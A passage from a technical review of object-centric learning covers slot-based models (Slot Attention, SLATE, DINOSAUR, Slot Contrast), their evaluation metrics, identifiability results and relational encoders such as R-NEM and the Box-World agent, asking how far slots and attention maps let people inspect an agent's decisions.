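The sum runs over the slots, so they compete for each position. If a position on the apple scores 2 with one slot and 0 with two others, the first slot gets about 79 per cent of the weight there and the others about 11 per cent each. Ordinary attention divides by a sum over positions instead, so several slots can give the same position a high weight. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, performance dropped significantly.

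Each slot then averages the features $v(x_i)$ at the positions it has won, and a small recurrent network, called a GRU, combines the average with the slot's previous contents:

$$u_j=\sum_i\frac{\text{attn}_{ij}}{\sum_l \text{attn}_{lj}}\,v(x_i),\qquad s_j\leftarrow \text{GRU}(s_j,u_j)$$

Three rounds are usually enough. The procedure resembles k-means, a standard method that assigns points to the nearest of several centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. Stripped of its learned parts, Slot Attention becomes a soft version of k-means and scores an ARI of 0.755 on CLEVR6. The full version matches IODINE:

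| Foreground ARI | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetris pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 0.962 | 0.904 | – |
| IODINE | 0.988 | 0.767 | 0.992 |
| Slot Attention | 0.988 | 0.913 | 0.995 |

Slot Attention also trained on CLEVR6 in about a day, while IODINE took a week on the same number of processors. The last score in the table leaves out one of five training runs, the one in which the model divided the images into stripes. Locatello and colleagues note that this run had a much higher reconstruction error, so a developer would catch it.

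IODINE's slots receive information about which pixels the other slots have already accounted for. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) points out that Slot Attention's faster loop keeps no such record, so several slots can represent the same component. This is most harmful in data where sources overlap everywhere, and less so in pictures, where objects mostly occupy separate regions. But even on CLEVR6, Slot Attention typically spread the background over all the slots, so blanking the pear's slot in such a model would also remove part of the floor.

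Random starting slots bring back the problem of changing groupings. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) reports that different random seeds lead to different slot assignments, and replaces the random draws with fixed starting vectors that the model learns. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) keeps some noise during training but starts from learned averages after training. With either method, the trained model always gives the same slots for the same image, which makes an agent much easier to audit. However, a model with fixed starting vectors would also group the ambiguous Tetris blocks the same way every time, and the inspector would have no hint that other groupings were possible.

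### What Slot Attention's masks can explain

Locatello and colleagues write that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se" and may equally well group by colour or position, depending on the task it is trained on.

They also showed that training on a task can produce object masks without any reconstruction. They trained the same module to list the shape, colour, size, material and position of every object in a scene, using labels for those properties but no outlines. The attention masks still followed the objects, with an ARI of 0.78 on scenes with up to ten objects. This is early evidence that Greff and colleagues' proposal could work. However, the labels came as one entry per object, so they gave the model almost directly the number of objects to look for and what set them apart, which is much more information than it would get from a reward of one point for an apple.

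The high scores in the table are for masks from the decoder, while the 0.78 is for masks formed by the attention shares inside the module. The 0.78 was also measured on harder scenes and after different training, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table. But an agent can run without the decoder, and then a person can look only at the attention shares.

Locatello and colleagues suggest inspecting the attention masks to check whether the slots have specialised in unwanted ways. They say researchers still need to establish how useful the masks are for explaining a network's predictions, especially when a person can't interpret the underlying features. They describe the masks only as a possible step towards more transparent predictions. This caution is justified because an attention mask shows only where a slot's information came from.

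### New targets for reconstruction

Slot Attention kept IODINE's decoder and pixel loss, and Locatello and colleagues expected it to struggle with textures as IODINE does. Its successors mostly changed what the slots have to reconstruct.

Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021), in *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*, described a "slot-decoding dilemma". A strong decoder can let one slot represent the whole image, as Engelcke and colleagues had found, but a weak decoder blurs the details. Their model, SLATE, first translates the image into a grid of codes from a learned vocabulary. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the codes one at a time from the slots and the preceding codes. SLATE produced much more convincing pictures than Slot Attention when the researchers recombined slots from different images.

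SLATE's decoder reads all the slots together, so it no longer produces a separate drawing and mask for each one, and a person inspecting the slots has to use attention maps instead. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) adds that powerful decoders of this kind may make little use of the slots and rely mostly on the preceding codes. A good reconstruction is then weaker evidence of what the slots contain.

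DINOSAUR reconstructs features from DINO, a vision network trained on unlabelled photographs, instead of pixels. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues chose these features because they vary little within an object (*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, 2022).

Two control experiments show that the improvement came from the new target. When the researchers gave the model DINO's features as input but kept pixels as the target, its masks were stripes. When they used DINO's features as the target, the model found objects about as well with an ordinary encoder trained from scratch as with a pretrained one.

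DINOSAUR was the first unsupervised slot model to work on varied real photographs, but its decoder still influenced what counted as an object. The model was better at telling individual things apart with a simple decoder that handled each slot separately, while with a transformer decoder it tended to put related things, such as all the people in a photograph, into one slot. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the transformer version scored 39.7 per cent for how well its masks covered whole classes of things, compared with 30.9 for the simple version. Someone who saw a slot covering two cyclists could easily conclude that the agent treats them as a unit, when the grouping came from a decoder chosen before the agent existed.

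Video raises the question of whether a slot stays with its object, which MONet's slots did not always do. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, introduced Slot Contrast, which keeps DINOSAUR's feature target and adds a penalty for slots that drift. For slot $i$ in consecutive frames it is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(s^i_{t-1},s^i_t)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{s'}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(s^i_{t-1},s')/\tau\big)}$$

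where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty reacts, and $s'$ runs over all the other slots in the new frame. The penalty is small when a slot resembles its own next version and differs from the rest. A model could cheat by learning very different starting vectors and ignoring the video. To prevent this, Manasyan and colleagues also include slots from other videos among the $s'$. Every video begins with the same starting vectors, so those vectors alone can't tell the videos apart.

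On YouTube clips of up to 76 frames, Slot Contrast scored a foreground ARI of 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the best version of its predecessor, VideoSAUR. When an object was almost completely hidden for a moment, VideoSAUR tended to reassign its slot, while Slot Contrast kept it. On synthetic videos, Slot Contrast separated objects better than VideoSAUR but drew less exact outlines. An inspector following one object through an episode would probably accept the less exact outlines, because it matters more that the object stays in the same slot.

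### The encoders of 2025 and 2026

In *MetaSlot*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) left IODINE out of their comparisons because its performance was outdated. They rebuilt DINOSAUR, SLATE, VideoSAUR and other models on DINOv2, a successor to DINO. On COCO, standard Slot Attention with these features reached a foreground ARI of 0.386, and their own method reached 0.403. The near-perfect scores of 2019 and 2020 were for images of rendered cubes and spheres, and even much stronger models still produce masks that agree only moderately with the objects people outlined in everyday photographs.

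The encoder's pretraining also affects slot quality. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports that encoders trained without labels, such as DINOv2, support reliable slots, while encoders trained to classify whole images lead to noisy ones. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) combines Slot Contrast with the newer DINOv3 for robot planning. It builds on C-JEPA, which uses VideoSAUR and plans well even though its slots split objects and mix them with the background.

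Researchers still claim that slots are interpretable in newer models. Liu and colleagues call theirs "markedly interpretable". Their method keeps a list of 512 learned prototypes and starts each slot from one of them. They show that slots from one prototype landed on keyboards and slots from another on umbrellas, while the fixed starting slots of an earlier method had no such consistent meaning. This consistency would help an inspector, who could learn once what a prototype stands for. But the evidence consists of selected prototypes, much like the selected numbers in MONet, and nobody tested whether people could predict what a given prototype would pick out.

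Unlike DINOSAUR, some recent models produce pictures again. They use the slots to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, adapted a pretrained diffusion model this way and could remove, replace or insert objects in video by editing slots. Such edits directly test what a slot controls, but they don't guarantee that each slot holds one object. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) found that in an earlier model of this type, information about one object could spread over several slots, and single slots could mix features of several objects. A pretrained generator can also draw a convincing pear from very little information, so its picture may contain details that are missing from the slot.

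## How object decompositions are scored and what the scores miss

The high scores of MONet, IODINE and Slot Attention are values of foreground ARI, the adjusted Rand index over object pixels. This score treats a set of masks as a way of sorting pixels into groups. Each pixel goes to the slot whose mask is strongest there, and pixels that belong to the background in the reference outlines don't count. The score then compares pairs of pixels. Of all $N$ pairs, let $t$ be the number that lie within one true object, $p$ the number that the model puts in the same slot, and $a$ the number that meet both conditions. Sorting the pixels at random into groups of the same sizes would make $a$ equal to $tp/N$ on average, so

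$$\text{ARI}=\frac{a-tp/N}{\tfrac12(t+p)-tp/N}$$

Suppose an apple and a pear cover four pixels each. The eight pixels form 28 pairs, 12 of which lie within one fruit. A model that outlines the apple correctly but splits the pear evenly between two slots correctly groups 8 pairs. Chance would give 12 × 8 / 28 = 3.43 and the maximum is taken as 10, the average of 12 and 8, so the score is (8 − 3.43) / (10 − 3.43), or about 0.70. A model that puts both fruits in one slot groups all 12 pairs correctly but scores 0, because chance would also give 12 with only one group. If each fruit has its own slot and the pear's mask also covers half the floor, the score is still 1, because only fruit pixels are counted.

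Two other common scores use intersection over union (IoU), the area that a mask and a reference outline share, divided by the total area they cover. Mean best overlap (mBO) takes the highest IoU that any mask reaches with each object and averages over the objects. Mean IoU (mIoU) first pairs masks with objects one to one, so a mask can count for only one object. For the same two fruits, the three scores are:

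| Error | Foreground ARI | mBO | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear split in half | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both fruits in one mask | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Each mask also covers four background pixels | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Unlike foreground ARI, the overlap scores penalise masks that spill past the object, and mIoU penalises merging more heavily than mBO does. But a mask covering only half the pear and a mask covering the whole pear plus an equal area around it both have an IoU of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that mIoU therefore can't distinguish masks that are too small from masks that are too large. Someone who blanks the pear's slot to test an agent needs to know whether the mask is too small, because half the pear may then remain in another slot.

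All of these scores can be computed without anyone looking at the model's masks. On rendered datasets such as CLEVR, the rendering program supplies the reference outlines, so human judgement comes in only when the designers decide what to place in the scene. On COCO, people drew the outlines, but for general use and not for any particular agent.

For video, a single score leaves out even more. Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, counted a mask as a match if its IoU with an object exceeded 0.5, then counted missed objects, false masks and identity switches separately. On videos of flat coloured shapes, clustering the pixels by colour detected objects better than every learned model did, finding 98 per cent of them for most of their time on screen, but it also produced about one false mask per real object. On the simplest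 videos, MONet applied frame by frame missed only 4 per cent of objects but switched identities in 20 per cent of cases. A version that passed its masks from frame to frame reduced the switches to 0.2 per cent. A segmentation score computed on separate frames would not show that difference.

### Too many slots or too few

Splitting and merging can also earn the same ARI. Suppose the scene holds one object of four pixels and two objects of two pixels, and the model merges the small ones. The ARI is again 0.70, exactly as for the split pear. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore separated the score into a precision and a recall:

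$$\text{ARP}=\frac{a-tp/N}{p-tp/N},\qquad \text{ARR}=\frac{a-tp/N}{t-tp/N}$$

Precision (ARP) falls when a slot mixes objects, and recall (ARR) falls when an object is spread over several slots. The split pear has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.53, and the merged small objects have the reverse. ARI is the harmonic mean of ARP and ARR.

These measures were used to test 225 combinations of slot numbers during and after training on CLEVR, with three Slot Attention models trained for each setting. CLEVR scenes need at most 11 slots, one for the background and ten for objects. Models trained with far more than 11 kept high precision but lost recall, while models trained with far too few lost both. Changing the number of slots after training did not fix either kind of model.

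A model trained with about the right number of slots was much more tolerant, and giving it extra slots afterwards made little difference. The researchers therefore suggest training on curated scenes where the maximum number of objects is known, then supplying plenty of slots for new scenes. They found the same overall pattern in two other slot models and on four more datasets.

Reconstruction quality was a poor indicator of splitting. Its correlation was 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with ARI, since a model can reconstruct a cube accurately even when it splits the cube into three pieces. A developer who picks the model with the best reconstructions may therefore pick one that splits objects.

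The training task made more difference than the architecture. For models trained to predict how the scene looked from another camera position, instead of redrawing the same image, recall fell noticeably only with far more slots than needed, such as 48 instead of 5. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect this is because the parts of an object always change together when the camera moves, so describing them separately brings no advantage. Giving a video model the location of each object in the first frame also helped.

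In the pictures, the pieces often looked like sensible parts, such as the separate sides of a cube. The researchers judged this by eye and leave open whether the pieces generally match parts that people would recognise. If they do, an inspector might be able to work with them, but would have to find and blank three slots to blank "the cube". The problem persists. Liu and colleagues designed MetaSlot to avoid a fixed number of slots, and *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) addresses the splitting of objects in video.

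### What a successful probe establishes

None of these scores uses the numbers in a slot. To test those, researchers usually match each object to a slot, train a probe on some of the scenes to predict the object's properties from its slot, and check the predictions on the rest. *Object-Centric Slot Diffusion* (Jiang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), for example, evaluates its model on property prediction as well as segmentation. The correct answers normally come from the rendering program, so no person tries to read a slot. Jiang and colleagues did interpret some slots themselves, when they sorted slots from many photographs of faces into clusters and found that the clusters corresponded to hair, faces, clothing and backgrounds.

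In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) note that any probe's success depends on both what information the slot contains and how easily that kind of probe can extract it. If only a deep network can read an object's colour from a slot, the information is there but a person is unlikely to find it.

Even a linear probe doesn't show that an agent uses what the probe reads. Suppose the probe detects "pear" along a direction $w$ in the slot $s$, while the first layer of the agent's policy reads the slot only along a direction $u$ at right angles to $w$. Then for any amount $\delta$,

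$$u^\top(s+\delta w)=u^\top s$$

Moving the slot along $w$ can change the probe's prediction from "pear" to "apple" without changing anything that reaches the policy. The probe could therefore classify every slot correctly while the agent treats the two fruits alike.

### Where the information sits

A probe can also succeed by combining numbers from several slots, in which case no single slot describes the object. Dang-Nhu's disentanglement measure detects this by recording where the probe finds its information. It starts from a table with a row for every number in every slot and a column for every property of every object. Each entry is the probe's reliance on that number for that property. Scaled to sum to 1, the entries act as probabilities, with $X$ a randomly chosen row and $Y$ a randomly chosen column. The two main scores are

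$$\text{disentanglement}=1-H(Y|X),\qquad \text{completeness}=1-H(X|Y)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the probe uses a number only for colour, knowing the row settles the column and the number scores 1. If the probe uses it equally for two out of four properties, it scores 0.5. Completeness tests the reverse. A colour stored as separate amounts of red, green and blue can be perfectly disentangled, but it isn't complete because it takes three numbers.

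Adding up the entries within each slot and each object gives a table of slots against objects, which shows whether every object has its own slot. Adding them across slots and objects gives a second table, of positions within a slot against object properties. If the third number meant colour in one slot and size in another, its row would mix the two properties and the score would fall, so this table also tests whether the slots share a format. Because slots come in no fixed order, the method alternates between fitting the probe and reordering the slots to match it. The method doesn't need the masks.

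On Multi-dSprites, the set of flat coloured shapes, the models with the best outlines did not have the best-separated slots (all values in per cent):

| Model | ARI | One object per slot | One property per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONet, image built with the attention network's masks | 95 | 52 | 39 |
| MONet, image built with the decoder's masks | 80 | 75 | 59 |
| GENESIS | 85 | 90 | 72 |

The slots of the first version of MONet don't need to contain accurate shapes, and Dang-Nhu gives this as the reason for their lower disentanglement. On CLEVR6, however, the two versions scored almost the same on all three measures, so the size of the trade-off evidently depends on the data. There were only three training runs per model. As with ordinary probes, the dataset supplied all the labels and nobody judged the slots.

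### When a model must find the right objects

These tests measure how well a trained model has done, but they don't explain when it should succeed. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved that, under certain conditions, a model is guaranteed to find the true objects without labels. They assume that an unknown function $f$ renders each image from true slots $z_1,\dots,z_K$, one per object, and that $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so that the image determines the slots. They add two conditions that effectively define an object:

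- **Compositionality.** Each pixel depends on at most one true slot.
- **Irreducibility.** However one divides an object's pixels into two parts $S_1$ and $S_2$, the parts share information:

$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1\cup S_2}<\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1}+\operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}$$

Here $J_S$ contains the derivatives of the pixels in $S$ with respect to the true slots, and its rank is the number of independent quantities that those pixels depend on. Suppose a pear has a position, a size and a colour. The pixels in each half depend on all three, and the whole pear depends on the same three rather than six, so the halves belong to one object. An apple has its own position, size and colour, so the pixels of the apple and pear together depend on six quantities, and they count as two objects.

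Suppose that a learned encoder is also smooth and invertible, that each pixel of its decoder depends on at most one learned slot, and that the learned slots are the same size as the true ones. By the theorem, every learned slot then describes exactly one true object. To see why, imagine two learned slots of three numbers each, with each slot describing half the apple and half the pear. By irreducibility, describing the two halves of the apple separately takes more than three numbers in total, and the same goes for the pear. The two slots would therefore need more than six numbers, but they have only six.

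The proof doesn't require objects to appear independently of one another, which is useful because cups and tables are separate objects that often appear together. But reflections and see-through materials violate compositionality, as do pixels on the border between an object and whatever it partly hides.

Existing models also violate the condition on size. Brady and colleagues trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of shapes that each had five properties, but gave each slot sixteen numbers. They scored each slot by how well a flexible probe could recover the slot's own object, minus how well the probe could recover any other object. As the theory predicts, the score tended to rise as reconstruction improved and as pixels came to depend on single slots. But the subtracted part was above zero for every kind of model, so slots also contained information about other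 objects. The researchers think the decoder ignores this extra information, which would explain why the masks are still accurate.

An agent that receives the slots directly could avoid the pear using information stored in the apple's slot, and the apple's mask and drawing would not show this.

Even when the theorem holds exactly, it guarantees only that

$$\hat z_j=h_k(z_k)$$

where $h_k$ can be any smooth, invertible function. Suppose a ball's true slot contains its horizontal position $x$, between 0 and 1, and its colour $c$, with red at 0.2 and blue at 0.8. A learned slot could contain $x$ and $c(1+10x)$ instead. Nothing is lost, because dividing the second number by $1+10x$ recovers the colour. But a blue ball at $x=0$ and a red ball at $x=0.3$ both have 0.8 as their second number. Someone who learned what that number means from balls at the left edge would mistake the red ball for a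 blue one. In a real slot with sixteen numbers, the meaning of each could depend on all the others. A flexible probe could learn to undo the mixing and would score well, while a person looking at the numbers would be lost.

### Attributes as directions

A slot would be much easier to interpret if changing a given property always moved it in the same direction. In *LINSLOT*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true of existing slot models. They rendered pairs of images that differed in one property of one object, such as a cube that changed from red to blue, and subtracted the object's slot in one image from its slot in the other. They repeated this with a second object undergoing the same change in another scene, then measured the cosine between the two differences, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

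For Slot Attention on simple CLEVR scenes, the cosine averaged 0.66 for the same change and 0.22 for changes in different properties. The same change gave the higher cosine in every model and dataset tested, but the two values were closer, at 0.22 and 0.10, for a diffusion-based model on scenes of scanned household objects. The researchers attribute these low values to slots that split or merged objects. Even a cosine of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, so a change such as "red to blue" moves slots in only roughly similar directions.

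Cosines also ignore length. In the example of the ball, the step from red to blue always points the same way but is four times as long at $x=0.3$ as at $x=0$. The editing experiments are therefore better evidence. Gandhi and colleagues took the difference measured on one object, added it to another object's slot and decoded the result. In their examples, the intended property changed. Colour changes in the simple scenes occupied roughly five dimensions of a 64-dimensional slot, so a person would have to track several directions for colour alone.

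Their own model, LinSlot, learns the properties without labels. It treats a slot as a sum of contributions from several blocks, each meant to hold one property:

$$s=\sum_j f_j(c_j)+b$$

The blocks compete for the contents of a slot much as slots compete for pixels, and each block must be a mixture of learned prototypes, which might be particular colours. Training the slots first and adding the blocks afterwards gave a disentanglement of 0.97 and a completeness of 0.73, compared with 0.85 and 0.60 when the researchers trained everything at once. There are more blocks than properties, so one property can still occupy several blocks, and someone has to find out what each block controls before naming it.

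Gandhi and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the blocks are recoverable up to their order and a shift (their proof also allows rescaling). This result and the earlier theorem do not together guarantee both objects and readable properties, because the LinSlot proof takes the slots as given and assumes that they are sums of this kind, and the arbitrary function $h_k$ in the earlier theorem need not produce such sums. The researchers name a proof covering both stages as future work.

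The researchers' main scenes for discovering properties contained two or three rendered objects. Their evidence from editing consists of pictures that they assessed themselves, without asking anyone else to predict or identify the changes.

### Whether good outlines predict useful slots

Singh and colleagues replaced the small probe with a language model that answers questions about images. They took slots from eight object-centric models and trained a small network to translate them into the format the language model uses for words. They then trained this network and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions about images, and tested the system on questions from standard benchmarks without further training. They ran the test with language models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

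The language model received each image as only seven slots, compared with 196 vectors when it received the features of DINOv2 directly. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the smaller language model answered 57.8 per cent correctly with DINOv2 and 49.7 to 53.9 per cent with slots. It scored 38.2 per cent when the researchers replaced the image with random noise, so a good part of every score comes from guessing well. The slots did worse when the model had to attach details to the right object, even though the method's main purpose is to keep each object's features together. In a test of choosing between a correct caption and a subtly altered one, they scored 68 to 77 per cent, against 82 for DINOv2 and 49 for noise.

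To find out whether better outlines go with more useful slots, Singh and colleagues compared four models built on the same features:

| Model | Overlap with reference masks on COCO (mIoU, %) | Correct answers on VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| mFRESA | 30.6 | 65.8 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 27.3 | 63.8 |
| StableLSD | 24.5 | 62.1 |

FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks but gave the worst answers, and the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.2. But four models are very few, and the negative correlation depends entirely on FT-DINOSAUR, since the other three rank in the same order on both measures. FT-DINOSAUR is also the only one whose image encoder was retrained, and the researchers suggest that doing this on a fairly small dataset may have damaged its features.

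They also compared all eight models on another set of questions and reported weak positive correlations between overlap and accuracy, 0.35 and 0.50 for the two language models. However, the correlations calculated from their published scores are −0.26 and −0.29. With only eight models, neither pair of figures shows a reliable relationship. The evidence does support their more modest conclusion that a segmentation score is a poor substitute for testing whether slots are useful.

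A correct answer may come from the wrong slot, so Singh and colleagues introduced a score called attribution-aware grounded accuracy. For each question, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each slot, then select as many of the most influential slots as there are objects needed for the answer. If the answer is correct, the score for the question is the IoU between the masks of those slots and the needed objects. Otherwise, it is zero.

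The best model, the researchers' own mFRESA, answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly but scored only 13.9 per cent on this measure. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average overlap of about 21 per cent on the questions it got right, so the slots that most influenced its correct answers mostly didn't match the objects in question. Some of the shortfall comes from imperfect masks, and sensitivity to tiny changes is weaker evidence of a slot's influence than the effect of removing the slot. A different way of calculating influence gave lower scores, though it ranked the models similarly. Still, this is the only one of these measures that connects an object's location with the slot behind a decision.

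The test took its questions and answers from existing datasets and used a segmentation model to turn boxes around the relevant objects into masks. No human raters took part. A language model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn to use an encoding that no person could follow, so the test shows how useful the slots are to another network but not how clear they are to people.

### Whether segmentation models have settled the matter

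For outlining objects alone, segmentation models now work better than slots. Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot models with SAM, trained on 11 million images, and HQES, trained on 151,000. Both are class-agnostic segmentation models, which outline things without naming them. On rendered scenes of 11 to 23 scanned objects, HQES scored 87.2 per cent for foreground ARI, compared with 71.1 for the best slot models. The gap in mean best overlap was much wider, at 63.8 against 29.9. This pattern is consistent with slot masks that roughly separate the objects but spill over the background, an error that foreground ARI doesn't penalise.

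FT-DINOSAUR, one of the slot models, was trained on this kind of scene, and HQES was not. But HQES learned from masks drawn by human annotators, which slot models do not use. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that there is no longer a good reason to insist on learning without labels. For someone who wants to inspect an agent, human-drawn masks are an advantage because they make a model more likely to divide scenes in ways that people recognise.

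They then built object vectors without slots. Their method, OCCAM, cuts each object out of the image, places it on a grey background and passes it through an ordinary image encoder. This helps interpretation, though they don't emphasise it, because a vector computed from a cut-out pear can't contain the colour of the apple beside it. Brady and colleagues found that slots do contain information about other objects. The outline of an OCCAM cut-out can still reveal something about what was in front of the object.

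*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* defends the continued use of slots by objecting that SAM produces masks without features, returns a different number of regions for each image and needs its settings adjusted image by image. Cutting out the regions and encoding them supplies the missing features. The other two objections matter more for an agent whose policy expects a fixed number of inputs, although many networks can accept a varying number. The paper also argues that very detailed masks are unhelpful when the aim is to understand a picture's overall layout, which is fair because the best outlines depend on the purpose.

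A stronger reply is that SAM2, a successor to SAM that tracks objects, did not recognise the same object across different scenes when *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) used its masks to train a model of three-dimensional scenes. SAM2's sharper masks led to better scores than slots on some measures, but SAM2 also missed objects absent from the first view unless a person prompted it again. An agent moving around a yard would constantly meet new objects, and an inspector would want the pear to have the same description in every game.

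*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) largely accepts the argument. It notes that no model has yet learned from scratch both to divide natural images into objects and to represent those objects, so it takes the masks as given and works only on the representation.

Rubinstein and colleagues themselves don't think outlines are enough. They say the field relies on segmentation scores because there is nothing better for photographs, where nobody knows the true properties of every object. They also found that choosing the right object was harder than outlining it. On ImageNet-9, which puts objects in front of misleading backgrounds, a standard classifier given the whole image was right 91.9 per cent of the time. When OCCAM used the correct label to pick out the relevant object, accuracy rose to 95.2 per cent. When it had to choose the object by the classifiers'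 confidence, accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent.

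## Relational object encoders and what their links show

An agent often can't tell whether an object matters by looking at that object alone. A key is worth fetching only if there is a lock it opens, and in the yard the rock matters only while it stands between the agent and the apple. A list of slots leaves such facts implicit, because each slot describes one object. A relational encoder computes them by comparing slots in pairs. A pair is easy to draw as an arrow between two objects, and some researchers have offered such arrows as a view of how the agent reasons.

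### From a list to a graph

In most relational encoders, slot $i$ receives a message from every other slot $j$ and uses the sum to update itself:

$$z_i'=f\Big(z_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,m(z_i,z_j)\Big)$$

The network $m$ turns a pair of slots into a message, $\alpha_{ij}$ weights that message, and $f$ combines the weighted sum of messages with the slot's existing contents. The same networks process every pair, so what the encoder learns from one key and lock can carry over to another.

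Suppose a room contains a red key, a red lock and a blue lock. The encoder gives the key a matching score of 2 with the red lock and 0 with the blue one. Attention turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, here $e^2/(e^2+e^0)=0.88$ and 0.12. Suppose also that each lock's message is a single number, and that later layers move the agent right if the number the key's slot receives is positive and left if it is negative. If the red lock's message is 3 and the blue lock's is −4, the key's slot receives 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 4 = 2.16, and the agent goes right.

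If the blue lock's message is changed to −30, the total becomes 2.64 − 3.60 = −0.96 and the agent goes left, although 88 per cent of the attention is still on the red lock.

So the attention weight alone would have misled an inspector. A learned edge, the whole message that a network computes for a pair, would have pointed to the blue lock, but real edges are vectors of many numbers with no obvious sign or size. The third option is to intervene by deleting the blue lock and running the encoder again. The red lock's weight then rises to 1, the total is 3 and the agent turns right, which shows directly that the blue lock caused the left turn.

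### Balls that light up when they collide

Van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues introduced R-NEM in *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (2018). It learns objects and their interactions together from video, without labels or rewards. It builds on a clustering method in which slots compete for pixels and each slot predicts its own pixels in the next frame. R-NEM adds messages between slots. For each pair, one network computes the effect $e_{ki}$ of object $i$ on object $k$, and another computes a weight $\alpha_{ki}$ between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so all can be near zero when nothing is interacting.

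The main test used 64 by 64 pixel black-and-white videos of four balls bouncing off each other and the walls, with heavier balls drawn larger. R-NEM predicted the next frame much better than ordinary recurrent networks and better than the same model without messages, including for balls that were colliding. It could also handle an invisible curtain that hid part of the scene. In one example, it correctly predicted where a hidden ball would reappear after colliding with another. Over the whole test set, its prediction error was 46.2, against 59.3 and 94.6 for two recurrent networks.

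Van Steenkiste and colleagues say that each weight encodes whether two objects interact. They illustrate this with pictures in which each ball is coloured according to the weights on the others, and a coloured ball lit up whenever there was a collision. They conclude that the weights replaced a hand-written rule from earlier work that let only nearby objects interact. The pictures are their only evidence, and they give no count of how often a high weight coincided with a collision.

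Van Steenkiste and colleagues also trained a version without the weights, which added up all the effects. It predicted four balls equally well and did worse only with six to eight. They think the larger number of effects pushed the total outside the range the network had learned to handle. This suggests that the weights partly serve to keep the total within that range. The effect network can learn to output almost nothing for distant balls without the weights.

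A weight of zero is more informative than a high one. The weight multiplies the message between slots, so a weight of zero blocks the message completely, while a high weight changes almost nothing if the message has a tiny effect. The pictures show the weights but not the effects. Slots can also influence each other by competing for pixels, which the weights don't cover.

A link is also only as clear as the slots it connects. R-NEM scored an ARI of 0.8 on four balls, and its longer simulations often failed when one slot held two balls. On the video game Space Invaders, van Steenkiste and colleagues gave R-NEM four slots, far fewer than the number of aliens. One slot held every other column of aliens together with the player's spaceship, apparently because they moved alike, so a link from that slot could concern any of these objects.

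### Keys, locks and pictures of attention

R-NEM predicts videos but does not choose actions. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues built the pairwise comparisons into an agent and listed interpretability among the benefits.

Their main task, Box-World, is a room of 12 by 12 pixels. A single coloured pixel is a key. Two adjacent coloured pixels are a box, with the lock on the right and the contents, usually another key, on the left. Each key works once. The agent has to open boxes in the right order to reach a gem worth 10 points. It earns 1 point for each correct box. If it opens a wrong one, it loses 1 point and the level ends. Several locks may fit the same key, so the agent has to look ahead to find the one that leads to the gem.

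The agent has no slots. A small convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and every cell of the grid, with its coordinates attached, counts as an entity. Each entity $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a vector $k_i$ for other queries to match (called a key in this literature, with no connection to the keys in the game) and a message $v_i$. The update is

$$a_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

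where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Several of these calculations, called heads, run side by side, and the agent can repeat the whole step. It then takes the largest value of each feature across the grid and passes the result to the layers that choose an action and estimate value.

Zambaldi and colleagues compared this agent with one that had extra convolutional layers in place of attention. They trained both on levels with up to four boxes to open:

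| Levels | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | over 98% solved | under 75% |
| 6 boxes to open | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes to open | over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

The last row is good evidence that the agent learned something general about unlocking. The result is based on the agent's behavior, so it doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of a picture.

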